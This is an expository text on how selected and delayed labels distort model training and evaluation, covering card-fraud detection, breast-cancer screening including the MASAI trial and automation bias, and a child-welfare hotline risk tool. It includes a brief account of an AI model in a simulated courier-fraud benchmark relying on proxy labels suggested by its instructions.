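The obvious approach is to put all the labels into one training set. The problem is that eight days of late labels amount to almost 1.5 million transactions, and the verdicts on 100 cards a day have little influence among so many. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one model on the verdicts and another on the late labels, and averaged their estimates:

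P(fraud | x) = ½ P_verdicts(fraud | x) + ½ P_late(fraud | x),

where x is the information about the transaction. Because alerts go only to the very highest averages, a transaction normally needs a high score from both models to reach an investigator.

The 2018 study tested this on more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders, made in parts of 2013, 2014 and 2015. All the models were random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. The late labels arrived after seven days. The table gives the average alert precision in each dataset. Its last column gives the larger dataset's AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random fraud above a random genuine transaction.

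| Labels used for training | Precision, 2013–14 | Precision, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 50% | 57% | 0.94 |
| Verdicts and late labels in one set | 54% | 61% | 0.91 |
| Verdicts only | 73% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Two models, averaged | 75% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Every label from the past week, with no delay | 58% | 63% | 0.96 |

Averaging the two models raised alert precision by 21 percentage points in the first dataset and 16 in the second, compared with pooling the labels. Most of the gain came from the verdicts, since the model trained on verdicts alone scored only two to four points lower. The late labels helped more with the overall ranking, where the verdicts-only model was the worst of the five.

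The bottom row assumes that investigators label every transaction correctly on the same day, which no company could achieve. Even so, it produced much less precise alerts than the verdicts did, so fresh labels can't fully explain the verdicts' advantage. The verdicts also concentrate on the borderline between fraud and honest transactions that look suspicious, which is where the model has to decide which cards to flag. In bail, selection by the decision-maker misleads a model about the people who were never released. Here it helps the model choose the top 100 cards, though it still makes the model worse at everything else.

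Importance weighting, the usual correction for selected data, made performance worse. It weights each training example in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so that kinds of case that are rarely selected count for more. But the system selects transactions because they look fraudulent, so the most likely frauds get the smallest weights. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the verdicts-only model, alert precision fell from 73% to 59% in the first dataset and to 68% in the second, and the AUC fell slightly too. Part of the drop may come from the different type of random forest they needed for the weighting. The same technique worked when they selected training cases at random from purchases above €500, so that selection no longer depended on how suspicious a transaction looked.

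Separate training also helped the system cope with change. The researchers joined non-consecutive months to create ten short datasets, each with an abrupt shift in the middle. After the shift, the averaged model lost 7.7% of its precision, measured by cards, and the late-labels model lost 12.5%.

The gains are likely to be smaller in practice, for two reasons. First, the experiments replayed old transactions, and each model raised different alerts, so the investigator's answer had to come from the stored label. This assumes that investigators never make mistakes. Second, the replay kept later frauds on cards that the company would already have blocked. The researchers withheld card numbers so that the models couldn't use them to recognise those cards, but the models could still have recognised some from each card's spending averages.

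This work started a line of research that has since produced newer methods. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, cites it as the basis for realistic evaluation and lists several successors. Carcillo and colleagues (2018), two of whom had worked on the original studies, studied the choice between checking likely frauds and checking uncertain transactions to learn from them. DISCO (2026) combines a newer kind of model with statistical control over the share of frauds it misses. Other researchers have studied what a company can know about its model before the outcomes arrive and when it can let the model act alone.

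### What an unreported transaction tells the model

A transaction that nobody has reported is probably genuine, but how probably depends on how long ago it took place. Let p be the fraud rate, and let F(t) be the share of frauds that someone has reported by time t. Assume for now that nobody disputes a genuine purchase. A transaction can be unreported at time t because it is genuine, with probability 1 − p, or because it is a fraud that nobody has reported yet, with probability p(1 − F(t)). These add up to 1 − pF(t). The chance that an unreported transaction is a fraud is therefore

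P(fraud | unreported at t) = p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t)).

A fraud rate of 2% is high for card payments but makes the arithmetic easy. At that rate, 10,000 transactions include 200 frauds. If cardholders have reported half of them after some time, 9,900 transactions remain unreported, of which 100, or about 1%, are frauds.

The same formula works for a single transaction if p is the model's estimate for that transaction. Waiting is then much less reassuring for a suspicious purchase than for an ordinary one:

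| Share of frauds reported so far | Ordinary purchase, p = 2% | Suspicious purchase, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 60% |
| 50% | 1% | 43% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 1.5% |

Recording every unreported transaction as genuine produces labels with a miss rate of μ = 1 − F(t) and no false alarms. This noise shrinks as the transaction ages, unlike the noise from a careless operator. The newest transactions in any training set therefore have the least reliable "genuine" labels, but they also show the latest kinds of fraud.

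The simplest remedy is a fixed waiting window. The company waits until F(t) is close to 1, trains only on transactions at least that old, and treats their labels as final. This is easy to run, but it leaves out the newest data. It also relies on F(t) getting close to 1. If cardholders never notice 5% of frauds, then in the example above ten frauds remain among the 9,810 unreported transactions however long the company waits.

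Delayed-feedback models also use the newer cases. One approach estimates the chance of fraud and the distribution of reporting delays together. A reported fraud counts as fraud, while an unreported transaction counts partly as fraud and partly as genuine, in the proportions given by the formula. An unreported purchase from an hour ago has hardly any effect on the model, because nobody would have reported it yet even if it were fraudulent. One still unreported after three months counts almost fully as genuine.

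Yasui and Kato (2022), in *Learning Classifiers under Delayed Feedback with a Time Window Assumption*, argue that such delay models are hard to specify and have performed poorly in tests. Their field is online advertising, where a person may click on an advert today and buy the product next week. The structure is the same, with a purchase in place of a fraud report. They combine a waiting window with all the newer data, which in card-fraud terms would work like this:

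1. Choose a window, say 30 days, after which labels count as final.
2. Take the transactions that are already more than 30 days old, so that their true labels are known.
3. Look at the records as they stood 30 days ago, and pick out the frauds that nobody had reported at that point. These show what today's hidden frauds probably look like.
4. Train on all the transactions with their current labels, but add a correction for the frauds found in step 3. The correction removes the penalty for scoring such cases as fraud and adds a penalty for scoring them as genuine.

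With enough data, the corrected penalty equals the one the developers would have computed from the true labels, provided the pattern of delays stays the same. Suppose cardholders used to report half of all frauds within a week, but thieves switch to small payments that people overlook, and cardholders now report only a quarter in that time. Of 200 frauds, 150 would be unreported after a week, but the correction would still allow for only 100.

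In card fraud, unlike in advertising, investigators resolve the most suspicious transactions on the first day, so reports arrive fastest for the frauds the model already scores high. The frauds still hidden after a week are mostly ones it scored low. A single F(t) for all transactions would therefore overstate how quickly the frauds the model needs to learn are reported. This is another reason to keep the verdicts separate, or at least to let the delay depend on whether the transaction triggered an alert.

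### Monitoring while outcomes are pending

The verdicts also help a company judge whether its current model still works. If 75% of alerts were frauds last month and only 50% are today, something has changed and the investigators will notice quickly. But they give no verdicts on frauds that never triggered an alert. In payment systems, companies often wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model fully, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*.

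In the meantime they watch indirect signs. They can compare this week's purchases or scores with those from the training period, or check whether several models have begun to disagree. They can also estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a model gives each of 100 alerts an 80% chance of being fraud, the estimate is 80 frauds. This works only while the probabilities are right. If fraudsters change their methods and only 50 of those alerts are frauds, the estimate is still 80.

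*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested some of these signs on about 590,000 online transactions, with artificial changes in the data and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. Together, the signs detected every change that altered the mix of transactions. They missed changes in which the mix stayed the same but different transactions were fraudulent, which no method could have detected from the transactions alone. Suppose thieves stop buying electronics at night and start buying train tickets by day, while equal numbers of honest customers happen to shift the other way. Every statistic that the company can compute without labels would stay the same.

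Fraudsters have an incentive to create this situation, because they try to make their purchases look like everyone else's. PRODEM, a newer system that Lebichot and colleagues (2025) developed with Mastercard data, learns from past data which observable signs came before a fall in performance. Its estimates are monthly, which may be too slow for a company that has to decide daily whether to trust its model. It also depends on future failures resembling earlier ones.

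### Random audits and the age of evidence

The direct way to find missed frauds is to check some transactions at random. This is easier for a card company, which only has to phone some customers about ordinary purchases, than for a lender, which has to give real loans to random applicants. But Dal Pozzolo and colleagues wrote that investigators would ignore requests to check transactions that looked genuine, since each check takes time away from checking a risky one. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, checking 100 random transactions a day would find about one fraud every five days, while checking 100 alerts can find dozens in a day.

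Deng has proposed a method, called freshness-constrained audit capacity, for deciding when the findings of such audits justify letting the system act without a person. The system automatically approves low-scoring transactions and blocks high-scoring ones, and it sends those in between to analysts. The company sets a limit on each type of error, for example that no more than 2% of automatically approved transactions may be fraudulent. It audits a random share of all transactions and receives each result after a delay.

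Deng proves that late results, however many there are, describe the past and cannot guarantee anything about the present without an assumption about change. Suppose the system is about to approve 1,000 transactions, which are all honest in one possible world and all fraudulent in another. The scores, purchase records and past audit results are identical in the two worlds, so any rule based on them must make the same choice in both. If it approves the transactions, the error rate is zero in the first world and 100% in the second. A rule can therefore guarantee an error rate below some limit in both worlds only by never automating anything.

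The second world is absurdly pessimistic, but nothing in the records excludes it. The company has to exclude it by assumption. Deng has it declare in advance a maximum rate, L, at which the error rate might rise per day or other period. The system may then automate a range of scores only if

U + L × (average age of the audits) ≤ limit,

where U is an upper confidence bound on the error rate found in the audits. Using more months of audits makes U smaller but raises the average age, so the company has to find a balance.

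In one of Deng's examples, a simulated company's lowest-scoring transactions only narrowly qualified for automatic approval. By the start of the test period, the company had results from 6,643 audits of these transactions, which found 85 frauds, or 1.28%. The upper bound was 1.906%, under the 2% limit, and the audits were 15 days old on average. With L set at zero, the transactions qualified for automatic approval, and 1.48% of those approved that day turned out to be fraudulent. If the company had allowed for a rise of even 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would have been about 2.06%, and that range of scores would not have qualified.

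Confirming a strict limit on the fraud rate takes many audits, even when none of them finds fraud. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, a company needs 149 clean audits. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. If the company has to reserve half of the 2% limit to allow for the age of its evidence, it needs 299 clean audits instead of 149. Deng requires more audits because he tests many score ranges on many days and wants the guarantee to hold for all of them at once.

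He tried the method on three public datasets. In each, an analyst had to review every case the system didn't automate, plus the audited share of the automated cases, so the automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100%.

| | IEEE-CIS, online payments | ULB, European card payments | Elliptic++, Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share audited | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Limit on fraud among approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
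| Automated, assuming no change | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Reviewed by people, assuming no change | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Automated, allowing a rise of 2.5% of the limit per period | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

The bottom row can't be used to rank the datasets because its periods are days in the first, hours in the second and longer time steps in the third. It does show that the amount of automation depends heavily on the assumption about change. In the online payments data, a permitted rise of 0.05 percentage points a day was enough to eliminate nearly all of the automation.

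Auditing more transactions can reduce the total review work, but only up to a point. In a comparison of audit rates for online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of transactions when the company audited 5%, and 23.2% when it audited 10%, because the additional evidence let the system automate more. The workload rose to 29.5% at a 20% audit rate and 37.6% at 30%, because audits took up most of the analysts' time. Delay makes the trade-off worse, since the company does the audits now and benefits later. In the Bitcoin data, at a 20% audit rate, automation fell from 75.3% with no delay to 42.4% with a delay of seven time steps.

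All of these audits were simulated. Deng took datasets with known labels, hid the labels, and revealed a random selection of them after a fixed delay. A simulated audit can reveal only the label on file, but a real one might find frauds that no cardholder ever reported, so the real error rates could be higher.

The larger difficulty is choosing L. Deng tried to estimate it from earlier audits, but the results were too sparse, and the upper bounds came out at roughly 8 to 16 times the entire error limit. The danger of guessing too low is that the rule will wrongly authorise automation. In another simulation, where the true error rate was just above the limit, this happened at most about 4% of the time with the correct allowance, as much as 61% with half that allowance, and nearly 100% with none. The figures of 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% are the best case because they all assume no change.

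There is no safe default either, because how much change a company can tolerate depends on the evidence it has. In three datasets, a permitted rise of 10% of the limit per month stopped all automation. Deng predicted the same result in a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank account applications, but 99.2% of the applications stayed automated. The evidence there was only a month old and left a wide margin below the limit. A threshold copied from another company could therefore be far too strict or too loose.

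### When past enforcement serves as the label

Card companies hear about some missed fraud from their customers, but on many platforms nobody reports the missed cases, and the only label is the action the platform took. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of this, set in a simulated food delivery company in New York. The company's database has 235 tables, and AI systems have to investigate problems in it and act on what they find. Because the researchers built the simulation, they know who is really committing fraud.

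In one task, the AI reviews 308 couriers whom the company's risk engine warned in the second half of the year but never removed. It has to remove those who steal orders. The instructions suggest looking at how the engine treated the couriers it warned in the first half, as a guide to what thieves and unlucky couriers look like. The true position in the first half was this:

| | Thieves | Not thieves | Total |
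|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the engine | 199 | 4 | 203 |
| Not removed | 254 | 202 | 456 |
| Total | 453 | 206 | 659 |

Removals were almost always justified, but more than half of the couriers who stayed were also thieves. As a label for theft, removal has a false alarm rate, ν, of 2% and a miss rate, μ, of 56%. Treating everyone who stayed as honest repeats the mistake of treating every undisputed payment as genuine, but here waiting doesn't help, because no customer will report the remaining thieves later.

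GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, made this mistake. It labelled a courier as a thief if the engine had removed them or staff had confirmed a theft, and treated the others as honest. It then trained several models and tested them on later cases from the same records, where they reached an AUC of 0.932. Among the 308 couriers, it acted against only one, who was not one of the 78 thieves it was supposed to find.

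The high test score measured how well the models reproduced the engine's decisions. Those decisions were informative on average, since μ and ν add up to well under 1. But the engine had warned all 308 couriers and left them alone, so any thieves among them were the kind it tended to miss. A model that had learned to reproduce the engine's decisions would clear them too.

The same model, given shorter instructions that left out the suggestion about the engine's history, compared delivery records with the buildings where the orders were supposed to go. It removed 65 couriers, of whom 40 were among the 78 thieves and 25 were guilty of something outside the task, so no innocent courier lost work. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran both versions with 47 combinations of model and effort setting. The average score was 8.8 out of 100 with the longer instructions and 32.0 with the shorter ones.

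The longer instructions recommended the bad labels, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would choose them on its own. The two versions also differed in other ways, including a description of the theft scheme, and each combination ran only once per version. But in both versions, the database contained the evidence needed to find many of the thieves. The model used its labels even though it wrote in its report that they were proxies and not independent proof.

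## Breast screening, where follow-up finds the missed cancers

A breast screening programme eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed, much as a card company learns about missed fraud, but only after months or years. A radiologist studies a woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and gives a verdict on whether to recall her for more tests. If those tests look suspicious, a doctor takes a biopsy and a pathologist examines the tissue. A woman who isn't recalled normally has no biopsy. If she has a cancer that the radiologist missed, she may notice a lump before her next screening, and doctors call a cancer found this way an interval cancer. Otherwise, a radiologist may spot it at the next screening, one to three years later depending on the country.

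European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, because one reader misses too many cancers. Radiologists are scarce, so programmes would like AI to do some of this reading. To judge whether it can, they need to know how many cancers the radiologists miss.

### Verification bias

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women and recalls 500, all of whom have a biopsy. Sixty of them have cancer. Over the following years, doctors find cancer in 20 of the other 9,500.

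| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Someone who looked only at the biopsied women would put it at 100%, because all 60 women with a confirmed cancer had been recalled. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the programme does not recall, is about 96%. Among the biopsied women it looks like 0%, because all 440 healthy women with a biopsy had been recalled.

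Epidemiologists call this verification bias. It is the medical form of the selective labels problem in bail. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that this bias always distorts sensitivity and specificity but can leave other measures intact. In this example, the biopsies still give the correct share of recalled women who have cancer, 12%.

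### The Begg–Greenes correction

In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that needs only a sample of the women who were not recalled. Suppose the programme picks 950 of its 9,500 at random, examines them thoroughly and finds two cancers. Simply adding them to the biopsied women gives a sensitivity of 60 out of 62, or 97%, which is still far too high, because the programme checked every recalled woman but only a tenth of the others. The correction scales each group up to its full size:

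sensitivity = (N₁ × p₁) / (N₁ × p₁ + N₀ × p₀),

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of women recalled and not recalled, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the checked women in each group who have cancer. Here N₁ × p₁ is 500 × 60/500, or 60, and N₀ × p₀ is 9,500 × 2/950, or 20. The estimate is 60 out of 80, the correct 75%.

The method assumes that checks are random among women with the same verdict and the same recorded characteristics (covariates). Suppose 500 of the women who were not recalled had reported a lump, and ten of those 500 have cancer. The other ten missed cancers are among the remaining 9,000 women. The programme checks half of the women with lumps and finds five cancers, then checks a tenth of the rest and finds one. If it recorded who reported a lump, it can scale up each group separately, and 5 × 2 + 1 × 10 gives the correct total of 20. If it did not, it has six cancers from 1,150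 checks, and it estimates about 50 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 55%.

De Groot and colleagues note that the assumption can't be tested with the data, because the information that would disprove it is missing. They suggest recording as much as possible about why patients were or weren't checked, then testing how much the result would change if something unrecorded had also played a part. Checking patients at random would avoid the problem, but it is hard to do. A doctor can't biopsy a breast in which nobody has seen anything suspicious, because there is no obvious place to put the needle, so the check would have to rely on another kind of scan or on waiting.

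Even a random check may find too few cancers to be useful. If the 950 women had included one missed cancer instead of two, the estimated sensitivity would have been 86%. With none it would have been 100%, and with four, 60%. The chance of finding none is about one in eight, as is the chance of finding four or more. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same weakness in published work. One study of a cervical cancer test had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases among the women it checked. A single missed case would have cut that to 70%. In their simulations, the corrected estimates were about right on average but varied enormously between runs. The problem is worse for good screening programmes, because they miss fewer cancers for a check to find.

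### Labels from years of follow-up

Waiting costs less than examining healthy women, and it covers everyone. McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, used it to test a model that researchers at Google Health, DeepMind and several hospitals had built. They could have scored the model on how often it agreed with radiologists. Instead they gave each woman a label based on what happened to her later:

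- Cancer, if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of the mammogram in England, or 27 months in the United States. This was the time between screenings plus three months for late appointments.
- No cancer, if at least one later screening found none.
- Women with neither were left out of the test.

The English test set had 25,856 women, 414 of them with cancer. Two readers judged each case, with a third opinion where they disagreed. About 23% of the women recalled turned out to have cancer, as did one in 182 of those not recalled. These figures imply that the radiologists recalled only about two-thirds of the 414 women with cancer. Labels based only on the first round of biopsies would have left out the missed cancers, so the radiologists would have appeared to catch every one.

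McKinney and colleagues explain that short follow-up favours the radiologists because they are the "gatekeepers for biopsy". A woman without symptoms is diagnosed with cancer only if a radiologist was suspicious. Longer follow-up weakens that link, but it also makes everyone look worse, since some tumours that appear in the third year weren't there to be seen in the first. The measured miss rate therefore includes both real oversights and cancers nobody could have found.

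Against these labels, the model had slightly better specificity than the first English reader and at least roughly equal sensitivity, but it did not beat the readers' combined verdict. It outperformed American radiologists, who read alone, by 9.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 5.7 in specificity. In a separate test of six American radiologists, the model's advantage was similar with one year of follow-up, so the longer follow-up can't explain all of its lead.

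Follow-up doesn't fully separate the labels from radiologists' verdicts. A cancer found at the next round is in the data because another radiologist recalled the woman. The model read old mammograms, so its flags couldn't lead to biopsies. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* describes the same limitation in its own data. If a model flags a real tumour that radiologists missed, and the tumour is not found during follow-up, the study counts the flag as a false alarm.

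### Why agreement with radiologists is not enough

Interval cancers are useful because they are found without a radiologist's recall. Suppose two models each flag 500 of the same 10,000 women. The first flags exactly the women the radiologists recalled. The second flags the same women, except that it replaces ten of the healthy ones with ten of the 20 whose cancers the radiologists missed.

| | First model | Second model |
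|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the radiologists | 100% | 99.8% |
| Cancers flagged, of 80 | 60 | 70 |

Agreement favours the worse model, as it did with the insurer's claims. The models would tie if the programme scored them on the 60 cancers found at screening, and only the cancers that surfaced later distinguish them.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports a similar result for two versions of a commercial model. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the old version. A test without interval cancers would have shown only the improvement, although the update had made the model no better at recognising the cancers that radiologists missed.

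Studies don't always count interval cancers. The review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* covered six studies that reported error rates for AI in screening. Two counted only cancers found at screening, while the other four also counted interval cancers, so sensitivities from the two groups aren't comparable.

A model shouldn't be expected to flag every interval cancer either. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* lists several causes besides radiologists' mistakes, including dense breast tissue that hides tumours. But interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, and more women die of them, so screening programmes have good reason to try to reduce their number.

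### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial compared screening with and without AI in a setting where the AI's flags could lead to real recalls. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how it worked. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women came for ordinary screening at four sites in the south-west of the country. A computer assigned each mammogram at random to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other group:

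1. A commercial system called Transpara gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read it if the score was 9 or lower, and two read it if the score was 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For mammograms scored 8 or higher, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, after finishing their own reading.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. For the riskiest 1% or so, their instructions were to recall unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

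*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, including the interval cancers, in January 2026. The table combines the two papers with the interval cancer counts that the researchers' university, Lund, published in *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
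|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Neither group had complete labels, since nobody biopsied the women who weren't recalled. But the comparison is still fair, because randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of hidden tumours, and both had at least two years of follow-up.

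The trial mainly tested whether the interval cancer rate would rise when most mammograms had one reader instead of two. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which met that criterion but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The headline of the university's announcement, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the counts, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11. There were also fewer large and aggressive interval cancers with AI, though Gommers and colleagues report those figures only descriptively.

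This is still much stronger evidence than a replay of old mammograms. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* said the main reasons for caution about applying the results elsewhere are that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and that its radiologists were fairly experienced.

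### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Some tumours grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else without ever knowing about them. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery or other treatment that does her no good. The biopsy correctly shows that the cells are cancerous, but screening is meant to find cancers that would do harm. A biopsy can't establish whether a tumour would have done so, and nobody can find out once a surgeon has removed it.

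This can make a screening method look better than it is. Suppose ten of the 60 cancers that screening found in the invented programme were harmless. The programme then found 50 of the 70 harmful ones, or 71%. A new model finds the same 60 cancers and 15 more harmless ones. Measured by biopsies and follow-up, sensitivity rises from 75% to 79%, because screening found 75 of the 95 known cancers. The share of harmful cancers found is still 71%, and 15 more women have had treatment they didn't need.

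The label for a harmless tumour also depends on the radiologist's verdict. If the radiologist recalls the woman, a biopsy finds the tumour and her label is "cancer". If the radiologist doesn't recall her, her label is "no cancer" unless a later screening finds the tumour, because it causes no symptoms. De Groot and colleagues call this differential verification, where researchers check some patients by one method and the rest by another, and the two methods define the disease differently. In their example, a pathologist can find a few inflamed cells in an appendix that would have recovered without surgery, while a doctor who waited would have recorded no appendicitis. They advise reporting accuracy separately for each method.

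In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although the two groups should have started with about the same number. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be due to chance. Others may be cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and finding these earlier is the aim of screening. The rest may be overdiagnosis. The higher sensitivity with AI doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, because most of the increase comes from the additional cancers found at screening. If there had been 93 interval cancers in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%.

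The types of cancer found give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues emphasise that AI did not increase the detection of low-grade in situ cancers, which are confined to the milk ducts and are the best-known source of overdiagnosis. Each group had three. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against six in the other group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next round of screening would help to explain the difference. If the AI group then had about 65 fewer cancers than the other group, the extra ones were mostly cancers found early.

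### Radiologists shown wrong advice

The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the AI's risk scores during reading to make them more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues call this intended influence a "beneficial bias". It helps when the score is right, but a wrongly low score could lead a radiologist to miss a cancer they would otherwise have caught. Researchers call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias.

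Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested for it with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, in an experiment that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The radiologists graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The supplied grades were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

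| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the grades right. The researchers simulated the AI and chose how often it would be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists would get wrong advice in practice. Also, not every wrong grade would have changed a decision about recall.

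*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* later found a similar pattern in a different task. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulging arteries, in 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. In cases where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as completely normal without its help, but only seven of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had only 30 such readings, and the experiment supports the general finding about inexperienced readers more than it does the figures for mammography.

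Radiologists in the MASAI trial recalled only 39% of the women whose mammograms the AI had put in the highest-risk group, although they were instructed to recall all but obvious false alarms. This is some reassurance that they didn't simply accept the AI's false alarms, but it doesn't show how they responded to low scores, where trusting the AI too much would mean missing a cancer. The interval cancer results suggest that any cancers missed this way did not outweigh the benefits, at least for this system and these readers.

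### Retraining on the new verdicts

Once a programme uses AI, its radiologists' verdicts partly reflect the model's scores. Suppose the model is bad at recognising one kind of tumour and gives low scores to 100 women who have it. Two radiologists without AI would have recalled 70 of them, but a single radiologist who has seen the low scores recalls 50. The miss rate in the labels, μ, has then risen from 30% to 50% for this kind of tumour. If developers train the next model on these verdicts, it may score such tumours even lower.

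Recent data will include corrections for the model's false alarms but few for its misses. If a high score persuades a radiologist to recall a healthy woman, further tests such as biopsy usually clear her within weeks. But if a low score persuades a radiologist to pass a woman with cancer, the label stays wrong until the cancer is found. If 30 of the 50 missed tumours appear within two years, waiting that long reduces μ to 20%. The methods for delayed labels in card fraud can help with newer cases.

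The programme also loses information about hard cases. When two radiologists read every mammogram independently, their disagreements show which ones are difficult, but in the MASAI procedure about 93% of the mammograms that the AI scored had only one reader.

Developers can't repair the verdicts afterwards by discarding those where the radiologist changed their mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms again after seeing an AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than their own judgment. The first kind of change adds information to the label, while the second mostly copies the model. Developers can't tell which kind occurred from a log that contains only the final grade.

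Radiologists should ideally record a verdict before seeing any advice. The MASAI procedure only partly did this, since radiologists read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks but could see its risk score throughout. Programmes should at least store the score the radiologist saw, because it affects who gets a biopsy and so must be a covariate in the Begg–Greenes correction.

A programme could also have two radiologists read a random share of mammograms without AI, as in the trial's control group. This would show what radiologists decide on their own, and follow-up would show whether they were right. But few women screened have cancer. If a programme screening 100,000 women a year set aside 2% of them, those 2,000 women would have about ten cancers found at screening and three or four interval cancers, at the MASAI control group's rates. With so few cases, it would take many years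 to learn whether the model tends to miss one kind of tumour.

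## Child-welfare hotlines, where verdicts and records measure different things

A child-welfare hotline worker has to decide whether the county should investigate the family a caller describes. No test can show whether a child is at risk, the way a biopsy can show whether a radiologist's suspicion was right in breast screening. The worker's verdict is one opinion about that risk, and the county's records mostly show what investigators and courts did next.

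Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, was the first place to give these workers a score from an automated risk model. Its hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe what happens to a call:

1. State staff classify the allegation. The law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. The rest, which mostly concern neglect, are for the county to judge.
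2. A hotline worker reviews the allegation and the county's records on everyone involved, such as past arrests and foster care placements.
3. The worker runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which shows a score from 1 to 20.
4. The worker recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
5. If the county investigates, a different employee visits the home and decides with a supervisor whether to open a case.
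6. An open case can lead to monitoring, to services for the family or, often as a last resort, to a court order removing the child from home.

Before the tool arrived, hotline workers never learned what happened to the families, whether or not the county investigated, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### What the score predicts

The first version of the tool, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, combined two models and showed the higher of their scores. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The other predicted whether there would be another call about the child if the county didn't investigate this one. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that version 2 dropped the second model partly because parents in a custody dispute may call repeatedly about the same issue, so a high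 score didn't necessarily mean danger. Black children were also more over-represented in calls than at any later stage of the process, and hotline workers found the calls that the second model scored highly less convincing as cases to investigate.

Version 2 predicts only court-ordered removal. If its highest score for any child on the call is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, the county investigates by default. A supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons. This default applies to 24% of calls. For another 4%, with low scores and no child under 12, the tool recommends against investigating. It makes no recommendation about the other 72%.

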